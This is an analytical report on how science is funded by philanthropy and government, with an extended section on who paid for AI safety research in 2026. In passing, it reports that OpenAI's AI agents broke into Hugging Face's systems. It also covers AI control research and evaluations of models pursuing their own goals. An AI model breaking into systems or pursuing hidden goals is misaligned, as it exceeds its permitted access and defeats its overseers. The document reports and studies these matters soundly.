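The evidence on race and disease is thinner. Broad listed campaigns against cystic fibrosis, melanoma and ovarian cancer, which mainly affect white people, and contrasted them with sickle cell anemia, which mainly affects black people. Scientists had known the genetic basis of sickle cell anemia since 1949, but no drug yet treated its underlying cause. He also noted that public funders had neglected sickle cell anemia, and that the financier Michael Milken's prostate cancer charity, which had raised over half a billion dollars, helped many black men. Gates had spent about $10 billion on global health, including malaria and tuberculosis. Personal experience clearly guides many disease donors, but a list of campaigns cannot show how medical philanthropy as a whole divides by race.

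### Which universities receive it

Elite universities do receive most of the money. In the 2015 survey, five institutions received half of the private money for the life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics. *Introducing SOURCE* (Tan, 2026) used tax filings to study grants from private foundations to 5,270 colleges and universities. Fifty-four of them, about 1 percent, received half the money. Harvard, Stanford and Johns Hopkins each got more than $2.5 billion, while 526 community colleges together got $1.3 billion.

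The concentration of philanthropic money should be compared with that of public money, because most colleges do little research and any research funder's money will look concentrated across all of them. Shekhtman and colleagues found that the amount an institution received from philanthropy was closely related to what it received from the NSF, and that philanthropic money was about as unequally distributed as NSF money. But Murray found that gifts, especially those from individuals, were more concentrated than federal money. The tax filings cover individuals only when they give through a foundation, which may explain part of the difference. Philanthropy does little to reduce the inequality among universities and may increase it.

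Donors also favor their own states, which received 49 percent of the money in the study by Shekhtman and colleagues. If geography had played no part, the figure would have been about 4.5 percent. The Lilly Endowment, for example, gave over 60 percent of its science and research money within Indiana. Local giving can help places that national donors overlook, but only if rich donors live there.

### Reich's objection and the replies

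Rob Reich's objection in *Just Giving* would apply even if donors chose well. He regards a large gift as an exercise of power, because it turns private wealth into influence over public matters. Voters can remove officials, and customers can abandon a company, but neither can do much about a donor they disagree with. Other taxpayers also bore part of the cost of these gifts, though they had no say in them. Under the tax rules when Reich wrote, a donor in the top bracket could save up to $37 million in income tax by giving away $100 million, and could also avoid capital gains tax by giving shares.

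Kastner replied to Reich and two other critics that donors control much less than people think. In 2016 donors and foundations chose the projects for $4 billion of basic research, less than 8 percent of the total at universities and institutes. Most of the other money he counted as philanthropic came from endowments, which universities and institutes control. He also said most established foundations rely on scientists to review proposals.

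Kastner counts endowments when he credits philanthropy with 44 percent of basic research, but leaves them out when he measures donors' power in the same article. This makes the donors look both generous and harmless. Leaving endowments out is partly justified, since Harvard rather than a dead donor decides how to spend much of its endowment. But many gifts come with conditions, and a university cannot move an endowment for cancer research to physics just because its priorities have changed.

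Small sums can also have a large effect in a small field. Tan estimates that the federal government spends about 16 times as much on scientific research as foundations give universities for it. In the humanities, which get little federal money, a foundation's preferences have more influence. The MacArthur Foundation supplied nearly half of the philanthropic money in nuclear security, so its departure affected the whole field.

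A better reply to Reich is that donors do not act as a single group. More than 7,000 funders each gave at least $1 million to research institutions over a decade, according to Shekhtman and colleagues. This variety is useful when the government restricts funding for a subject for political reasons. In 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but not private funding. Harvard scientists turned to donors, who provided $40 million for a stem cell institute in less than two years.

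The variety has limits, though. The top 200 funders gave 66 percent of the money, and funders that shared one recipient tended to share others, so a scientist rejected by one foundation may find the next one much like it. The public also cannot easily see what donors are doing. Foundations' tax filings give no specific purpose for about 40 percent of the money Tan studied. Individuals and limited liability companies, such as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, do not have to list their gifts. Science philanthropy's modest size makes Reich's objection less urgent, but fuller disclosure would address it more directly.

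### Did private giving weaken public support?

Some politicians saw private science as a way to save public money. At a congressional hearing in 2013, a nonprofit group presented its plan for a space telescope to look for dangerous asteroids. The telescope would cost $450 million, about half of what the group said the government would have spent. Republican committee members were delighted, but the group never raised enough money, and NASA went on to develop its own asteroid telescope.

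The Allen Telescope Array in California, which searched for signals from other civilizations, had a similar problem after it was built. Murray reports that Allen and other donors gave over $60 million for the array, while California and the NSF helped pay to run the observatory. Both reduced their support from 2008 because of state deficits and disappointing performance. Allen gave more, but not enough, and the array shut down in April 2011. It reopened that December with money from the public and the Air Force.

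These failures gave legislators good reason to doubt that donors could replace agencies. Science donors said the same. Conn, then president of the Kavli Foundation, told The New York Times that philanthropy was "no substitute for government funding". Nobody has shown that gifts caused the budget cuts of the early 2010s, and the wider fight over federal spending was an obvious cause.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

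For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed much deeper cuts. Congress rejected most of them in laws that the president signed in January and February 2026. The table uses figures from the American Geophysical Union's *Science Funding for FY26 Secured* (2026) and, for NIH, from COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bills*:

| Agency | Change the White House requested | Change Congress made |
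|---|---|---|
| NIH | −40% | +0.9% |
| NSF | −57% | −3.4% |
| NASA science | −47% | −1.1% |
| Department of Energy, Office of Science | −14% | +1.9% |

Scientists lost grants even though budgets were nearly flat. By early 2026 the government had terminated billions of dollars in life science grants and withheld or canceled thousands of new ones, according to the Milken Institute. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), reports that NIH committed all its money in both 2025 and 2026 but made fewer awards each year, and made them later. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF grants were more than a billion dollars behind the usual pace just before the 2026 fiscal year ended.

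NIH could spend its whole budget on fewer grants partly because it had begun paying for more of them up front. A four-year grant of $500,000 a year normally takes $500,000 from the first year's budget. If the agency pays for all four years at once, the grant takes $2 million, and three other scientists who might have started that year have to wait.

The 2027 budget was still unsettled in early December 2026. House appropriators wanted to cut the NSF by 20 percent and NASA science by 17 percent, while Senate appropriators proposed modest increases for both (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A stopgap bill provided temporary funding until December 11. It also suspended a proposed rule that would have given political appointees authority over research grants (Kovac, 2026, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*). Reich's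 supporters can point out that public funding, unlike private giving, is accountable to voters, but scientists overwhelmingly opposed accountability through political appointees because they feared it would politicize research.

### What foundations offered and what they declined

In a survey by the Alliance in 2025, nearly 80 percent of the funders who answered said that they were changing their grants, or considering it, because of the federal disruption. Feder describes what several of them did, mostly for scientists early in their careers:

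- The Moore Foundation set aside $55 million, of the more than $210 million it spent on science in 2025, for about 400 postdoctoral researchers at 30 universities.
- The Simons Foundation offered research institutions in New York State $45 million to hire 55 junior professors, and added $33.7 million to two existing programs.
- The Kavli Foundation expanded a program for scientists whose work had been disrupted, first used for Ukrainians, from 5 fellowships to as many as 20.
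- The Research Corporation gave $800,000 to 11 of its current and past grantees who had lost federal money or were still waiting for it.

The Packard Foundation also gave the Alliance $3.5 million to manage a relief fund for postdoctoral researchers, according to the foundation's *Science Philanthropy Alliance Inc*. The published amounts add up to about $138 million, some of it spread over several years. That is less than 3 percent of the $5.2 billion that the White House wanted to cut from the NSF alone. Harvey Fineberg, the Moore Foundation's retired president, said that philanthropies could "fill gaps, not gulfs".

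None of these foundations offered a general replacement for lost federal grants. The Research Corporation chose the grantees in most urgent need and looked for evidence that they were adapting to lower federal funding. Many foundations also avoid long commitments even in good times. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas who relies mostly on philanthropy, told Feder that federal agencies renew grants for good work, while foundations lose interest once an idea is proven and no longer risky.

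New fortunes will not soon change the proportions of private and government funding. Allen, who died in 2018, left $3.1 billion to a new Fund for Science and Technology, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026). At a payout of 5 percent, that would provide $155 million a year, less than 2 percent of the NSF's budget. People who have grown rich from AI may eventually add much more.

### Higher taxes on endowments

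Congress also reduced the income that universities could keep from past gifts. Since 2018 the richest private universities had paid a 1.4 percent tax on their endowments' investment income. The tax law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, raised the rate to 4 percent for those with more than $750,000 of endowment per student and to 8 percent for those with more than $2 million, starting in 2026. It exempted universities with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students.

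Private foundations did not face a similar increase. The House had voted for a 10 percent tax on the investment income of foundations with at least $5 billion in assets, but the Senate removed the provision, and the rate stayed at 1.39 percent for all foundations. The law did make large gifts slightly more expensive for the rich. From 2026, a donor in the top bracket saves at most 35 cents of income tax per dollar given, down from 37, and cannot deduct gifts worth less than 0.5 percent of income.

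The endowment tax matters more for research. A university in the top band now owes $80 million on $1 billion of annual endowment earnings, up from $14 million. The extra $66 million is more than the Moore Foundation set aside for postdoctoral researchers at all 30 universities.

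## Who pays for AI safety in 2026

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It includes alignment (making a system's goals match what its developers want), tests for dangerous abilities, and ways to monitor systems that nobody fully trusts. Governments, companies and foundations all pay for this work, as they did for science after 1945, but public money has not overtaken private giving. One grantmaker now commits several times as much to AI safety each year as the best-known public bodies in the field have to spend, and it expects much of the next wave of gifts to come from people who own shares in AI companies.

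### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began funding AI safety in 2015, when few people worked in the field. It paid mainly for training programs and small research centers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its first grant to the training program now called MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the program was a side project for some students. MATS classes have since grown from five fellows to around 100, and MATS reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies and government institutes. Open Philanthropy's most disputed early grant was $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in 2017. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI later became one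 of the largest AI businesses, and critics think the grant helped start the race that safety funders now want to slow.

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In a March 2026 letter, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, still warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Its staff had limited time, which they could spend either on larger grants to existing groups or on starting new ones that would need more money later. By May, the organization expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, its largest donor.

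The higher forecast seems to have been right. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a broader category, which adds security and field-building to technical research:

| Year | Technical safety grants | Technical safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | over $1 billion (expected) |

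In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It gave two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff had come to think AI capable of transforming society might arrive within a few years, and they expected many new donors. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now can prepare them to use later gifts well.

These are commitments, and grantees will spend some of the money after 2026. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three. Some of the money the Rockefeller Foundation appropriated in the 1930s was also spent in later years, so research spending can be ordinary in a year of record commitments. Nobody has a reliable total for all donors. *Grantmaking for AI safety*,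 published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that itself depends on grants, says the exact amount is hard to know.

### Public institutes and company laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute is the largest public body working on AI safety. In 2025 its annual budget was about £66 million (roughly $90 million). It tests advanced models and funds outside researchers through a grant program called the Alignment Project. The program opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. That total includes public money and contributions from companies and philanthropies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences.

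The American counterpart is much smaller. Congress let the US AI Safety Institute spend up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. On these figures, the two bodies together had about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The comparison leaves out military research, university grants from general science agencies, and what a government can get without paying, such as early access to an unreleased model. But AI safety has had nothing like the wartime contracts of the 1940s.

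Companies probably spend more on AI safety than either governments or foundations do, but they do not publish comparable accounts of that spending. Even if they did, safety spending would be hard to separate from product spending, because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably serves both purposes. Companies' pledges are not a reliable guide to what they spend either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control future superintelligent systems, but it disbanded the team within a year.

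Berger wrote that people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. Employing 100 such people at $2 million each would cost a company $200 million a year, not including computers. That is more than the total of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025. High company pay also makes independent research more expensive, since nonprofits have to compete for the same people.

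Some companies also support outside researchers, usually in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers $250 million in computing power over five years, according to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026). That $50 million a year is more than half the UK institute's 2025 budget, but computing time can't pay salaries, and its value depends on the price Nvidia sets. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers much smaller awards of up to $50,000 in credits for its own service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

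AI companies now keep most of their safety research in-house. Anthropic, for example, said in October 2026 that its work on safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would stay within the company (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Philanthropy pays for much of the safety research done outside these companies. This division of labor is closer to that of American science in the 1930s, when foundations were the main funders of researchers outside industry and government, than to that of the 1950s.

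### Resolution

After the war, foundations handed some of their work to governments. The nonprofit Resolution is an example of movement in the opposite direction. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving has approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, for the new organization.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution wants to combine mathematical theory with careful experiments and have AI systems do part of the theoretical work. It hopes either to give people better reasons for confidence in alignment or to find out why alignment is hard. It won't train large models. It will pay well above nonprofit and academic norms but won't match the equity that AI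 companies offer.

The grant is nearly twice the UK institute's yearly budget and more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. A public agency could hardly commit so much to a new organization so quickly, and might not be allowed to pay such salaries.

A leader and a line of research have moved, but the foundation did not have to rescue a program that the British government had closed. The UK institute still exists, and its staff can do things that Resolution cannot, such as advise ministers from within the government. In its announcement, Resolution attributes the move to the new abilities of AI systems and the new supply of money, and does not complain about public funding. But the announcement suggests that philanthropy can now offer more than the state for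 ambitious research outside the companies.

Resolution starts with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, so it would be even more vulnerable if that funder left than nuclear security groups were when MacArthur left. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources later, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the wealth created by Anthropic's stock market listing.

### Gifts from AI company shares

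The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns 26 percent of OpenAI and appoints its board. Olson puts the stake at about $130 billion. In October 2025 the foundation promised $25 billion for medical research and what it calls AI resilience, but gave no timetable.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an article on a machine-run news site, notes that stockholders had to approve the fund and that Anthropic had given no date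 for the vote.

Employees may give a great deal too. Anthropic matched some early employees' donations three to one, so a gift of $1 million in shares could bring a charity $4 million. The company says about half of its employees take part in donation matching. Many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger, assuming both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, projected about $40 billion, between four and five times the Gates Foundation's annual budget. If 5 percent of Ransohoff's figure went to AI safety, the field would gain $1.85 billion a year, nearly double Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026.

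Nobody knows whether it will be 5 percent. Anthropic has described its fund as a way to make possible kinds of giving that the company does not do itself, and has named AI's effects on jobs as one potential use. Charities that fight poverty or work for animals are also preparing for gifts. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", but he thought the urgency AI donors feel might make them give faster. Pledges of shares are therefore weak evidence of future safety budgets, and the large grants of 2026 mostly came from elsewhere. Good Ventures' money originally came from the fortune Moskovitz made from Facebook, which he co-founded.

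### The conflict of interest and the donors' replies

A researcher who finds that a company's models are dangerous may lower its share price. If the researcher's funder owns shares in the company, the funder then loses money because of work it paid for. The funder may never interfere, but researchers can guess which results would be unwelcome. Groups that own no shares, and whose donors own none, have the same problem if they hope for gifts from AI company employees.

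AI safety funders pay people to judge the industry that is making some of their donors rich. Older foundations rarely had this problem in science. The molecular biologists funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, for example, were not investigating the safety of oil. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood, one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood could also be suspected of bias against OpenAI, because its funder's main donors are a couple who had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

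Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were among Anthropic's earliest investors, and he sat in on its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. Moskovitz told The New York Times in a statement that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down (Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

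The transfer deals with the concern about personal gain, and a donor who publicly asks a company to slow down is plainly not trying to raise its share price. But the nonprofit's budget may still depend on that price, and because the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, outsiders cannot tell whether it funds research on Anthropic. Naming it would do the couple little harm and answer much of the criticism.

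Coefficient Giving has committed future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Profits on that equity would buy nets instead of enlarging Coefficient Giving's budget for AI grants, which weakens one incentive to favor the companies it invests in.

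Anthropic says that its fund will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving, but the fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it will not have to disclose its gifts. If the fund paid for outside safety research, Anthropic would be choosing its own critics unless someone else chose the recipients.

Personal ties add to the difficulty. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, moved there that November to help design the character of its models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that he had shown the post to communications staff at both organizations but was speaking only for himself. Such moves are natural in a small field where companies employ many of the experts, but they mean that a grantmaker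 may have to judge work about former colleagues.

### If the shares fall

AI safety donors could all become poorer at the same time if AI companies lost value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large safety donor, had much of their wealth tied to AI. He also asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher.

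A fall of that size would have the following effect on the three largest stakes, in billions of dollars:

| Source | Value at the prices above | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 130 | 26 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 112 | 22 |
| Anthropic's planned fund | 75 | 15 |
| Total | 317 | 63 |

The remaining $63 billion would still be about 60 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, enough in principle for the field to survive the crash comfortably. But most of this money is not reserved for safety, and groups that had hired staff in expectation of new gifts could be in trouble long before the donors ran out of money. Julius Rosenwald's fund nearly failed after the crash of 1929. A more recent warning for AI safety groups is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, after which the charitable fund financed by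 its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, could not pay all the grants it had promised.

Another of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. On this view, AI shares are a sensible investment for a safety donor, since they pay most when AI is advancing fastest and the need is greatest. The argument works only if share prices rise and fall with the danger from AI. A technical dead end would reduce both. But Chen himself raised the possibility that the government could shut Anthropic down in favor of a competitor. Its shares would then collapse, and safety researchers would lose their donors while the technology kept advancing.

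## Possible roles for philanthropic AI safety funders

Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving cannot pay safety researchers as much as AI companies can, and they cannot pass laws as governments can. Their money is most useful for work that companies and governments neglect, or that people would trust less if a company or government paid for it. At least six kinds of work might qualify.

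### Independent evaluation and criticism

AI companies test their own models and publish reports on the risks, but outsiders cannot tell what the reports leave out. Governments can test models too, but a government that sees its AI companies as a national asset may not want to embarrass them. Foundations could pay for independent tests. In 1965 the Ford Foundation proposed a similar role for foundations, paying for independent evaluations of government programs.

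METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. Anthropic had argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue goals of their own. The reviewers thought the company was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to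 veto or redact their review but did neither.

Evaluators have since gained much better access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that a METR team will have access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

METR published its next results on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.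 METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

A foundation can therefore make an evaluator financially independent, but the evaluator still needs the company's permission to see the evidence and share it, which seriously limits what philanthropy can achieve here. The methods are also immature. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the independence of outside evaluation.

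Companies will also pay for evaluation themselves. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year per company.

But as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither was available yet.

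A foundation that paid Anthropic's share of the costs would be subsidizing a company worth more than a trillion dollars. It could do more by funding evaluators that companies do not choose and critics they would not hire. For example, according to Stan, Redwood Research had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving when it helped investigate OpenAI's agents.

Companies may even welcome such critics. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to Nathan Calvin, who had published a list of complaints about the company. Amodei disagreed with much of the list but wrote that the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinize AI companies. Anthropic has an obvious reason not to fund that work itself.

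### Research with no commercial use

AI companies readily pay for safety research that also improves their products, but they have less reason to pay for mathematics that may never help a model they sell. Public agencies tend to prefer applicants with a long record. The Sloan Foundation started its fellowships for scientists who had not had time to build such a record.

Current grants for theory vary widely in size. Coefficient Giving has promised $160 million to Resolution, which combines theory with experiments. On Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, one fund has offered $15,000 for translating mathematical AI safety research into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

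The researcher Dan Braun thinks such work is still too rare. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), he wrote that jobs and funding in the field discourage ambition, and he thanked people whose ambitious projects had not worked out. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was less enthusiastic. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had worked on theory. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to determine what the parts of a neural network compute, had probably been bad for the field, because its researchers could have done something more useful.

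Shlegeris is not a neutral judge because Redwood works on a different approach, but talented people are scarce enough for his objection to matter. Companies also do a lot of interpretability research, so the field as a whole is no longer neglected.

How much theory to fund depends largely on which danger a funder expects. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* argues that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly be catastrophic with anything like today's level of theory, and therefore favors technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to AI far more capable than people. A funder more worried about systems that companies will release next year would sensibly spend more on testing and monitoring.

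### Training and early-career support

Companies hire people who can already do safety research, and universities can take years to create new courses and posts. Foundations have often filled this gap in other fields. The Whitaker Foundation did so most thoroughly, funding 1,500 junior faculty members in biomedical engineering.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, combines research and training. It raised more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 and start programs that would support at least 20 fellows a year.

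AI companies are among the main beneficiaries of safety fellowships because they employ many of the graduates. If a company would have trained these people itself, the foundation has saved it money without increasing the number of safety researchers. Companies could reasonably pay for some of the places, as long as they did not choose the fellows or the topics.

Nobody has shown how much the training contributes, either. MATS, the largest program, admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger. At that rate, a class of 100 has roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants, and the best of them might have found safety jobs without the training. The large number of applicants also makes a good test possible. MATS could identify, say, 60 applicants near the cutoff, admit 30 of them by lottery, and compare the two groups' careers a few years later. That would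 be a better test than any available to the evaluators of the Markey Trust's scholars program.

### Shared tools, data and computing

Academics often cannot afford enough computing power to study large models, and companies have little reason to build tools that help their competitors. The Sloan Foundation dealt with a similar problem in astronomy by helping to pay for a sky survey whose data anyone could eventually use.

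A useful tool can start with very little money. According to *regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, two donors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a shared tool for interpretability research, and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom in July 2023. Computing and offices cost more. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* offers researchers shared resources, and the center has a computing cluster. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* provides grants, office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin.

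Foundations have little advantage in providing computing power. Nvidia can supply its own chips more cheaply than a foundation can buy them, as it has promised to do in Britain, and governments can build national facilities. Computers also go out of date within a few years, so a foundation would soon have to replace any it bought.

Companies sometimes support research that could embarrass them. Thinking Machines gives researchers credits for its own service, which limits how they can use the credits, but its suggested topics include whether people can strip the safeguards from openly released models and how much these models add to the harm that was already possible. Foundations may be most useful in paying for software and data that everyone can use, and for computing when a researcher needs to test a supplier's own models without its approval.

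### Advocacy for budgets and rules

Philanthropic funders could support advocacy for more public spending on AI safety research. AI companies lobby for rules they find acceptable, and a government agency cannot easily campaign for its own budget. Mary Lasker showed how much an outsider could help increase public research budgets, although she worked with officials who already wanted to spend more.

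Private foundations still may not lobby or support candidates, but under Treasury regulations a foundation can give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, provided the grant is not earmarked for lobbying. It can also pay for the non-lobbying part of a project. If $200,000 of a charity's $1 million project is for lobbying, a foundation can safely give up to $800,000. Nonpartisan research does not count as lobbying, so foundations can pay for much of the evidence and expertise that legislators use.

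One example is Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* program, which funds research and meetings on how "middle powers" could make AI safer. These are countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada that have some influence over AI but do not lead its development. They could, for instance, evaluate models or check that the United States and China keep an agreement. The program offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

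Election money has to come from elsewhere. A political committee called Leading the Future entered the 2026 campaign with more than $100 million from opponents of AI regulation, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October the committee had reported a quarter with no new donations, while committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of money. Individual donors can pay for this work as citizens, like Lasker did, but voters may not care whether the money came from a donor's foundation or personal account.

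Rob Reich's complaint about unelected donors applies most strongly to advocacy, because it can lead to laws that bind everyone, while paying for a telescope doesn't tell anyone else what to do. Donors who own shares in AI companies also have a conflict of interest, since a safety rule could hurt one company more than another. Publishing their holdings and the policy positions they fund would help, though it would not make them accountable to voters.

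### New organizations for problems nobody owns

Some problems are not the responsibility of any company or agency. For example, a company has no duty to check whether its rivals are keeping an international agreement, and a government may not yet have an office to do so. Funders that only respond to applications may never hear about such problems. The Ford Foundation filled a similar gap in 1974, when it helped create an organization to test job programs.

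Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start ambitious AI safety projects on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Luke Muehlhauser, who manages a team of AI grantmakers there, has said the field needs dozens of new projects. His examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies, ways to verify international agreements, and more specialized auditors. His team identifies a gap, looks for a founder and helps the founder get started.

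A small grant can help start an organization. *regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes how a grantmaker paid for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an AI consciousness researcher who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluations officially commissioned by an AI company. Austin Chen has also started Surplus, an incubator for AI safety software, which he discusses in *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects*.

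A funder that helps start an organization may lose its ability to judge the result. Grantmakers who thought of the project, recruited its founder and persuaded their own managers to support it will find it hard to admit that it is failing. Coefficient Giving could reduce this problem by having people from outside the team decide whether to renew these grants. A new organization also has to hire from the same small group of people as existing ones, so it may add less than one would expect from its budget.

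### Are grantmakers or good projects scarcer?

Muehlhauser argued in May 2026 that AI safety had more money than its grantmakers could direct. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but few people could find and check good projects. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He wrote that if the organization hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours agrees that there are too few grantmakers.

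The writer Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He named five groups, including METR and MATS, that he thought could put another $10 million to good use immediately. He had also sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has people study applications for a month or two and then gives away millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this process worked, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it did not.

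Muehlhauser replied that a good group could still lack money for several reasons. It might want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, or have only recently found a use for more money. It might be waiting for a review, or its extra spending might do some good but less than the alternatives. He also said that most of the new employees' time would go to strategy and finding founders, work that takes much longer than judging applications.

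Even if each of the five groups on Alexander's list had received $10 million, the total would have been $50 million, or only 5 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. Somebody would still have had to find uses for the rest. But his point about waiting is good. If groups with a strong record are waiting for review, a funder can renew their grants quickly and leave its staff more time for new ones.

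Coefficient Giving's later spending fits both arguments. Its huge commitments in August show that a shortage of staff had not stopped it from spending. But much of its recent money went to a few very large grants, as one would expect if it were short of staff, because a $70 million grant does not take 70 times as much work as a $1 million grant.

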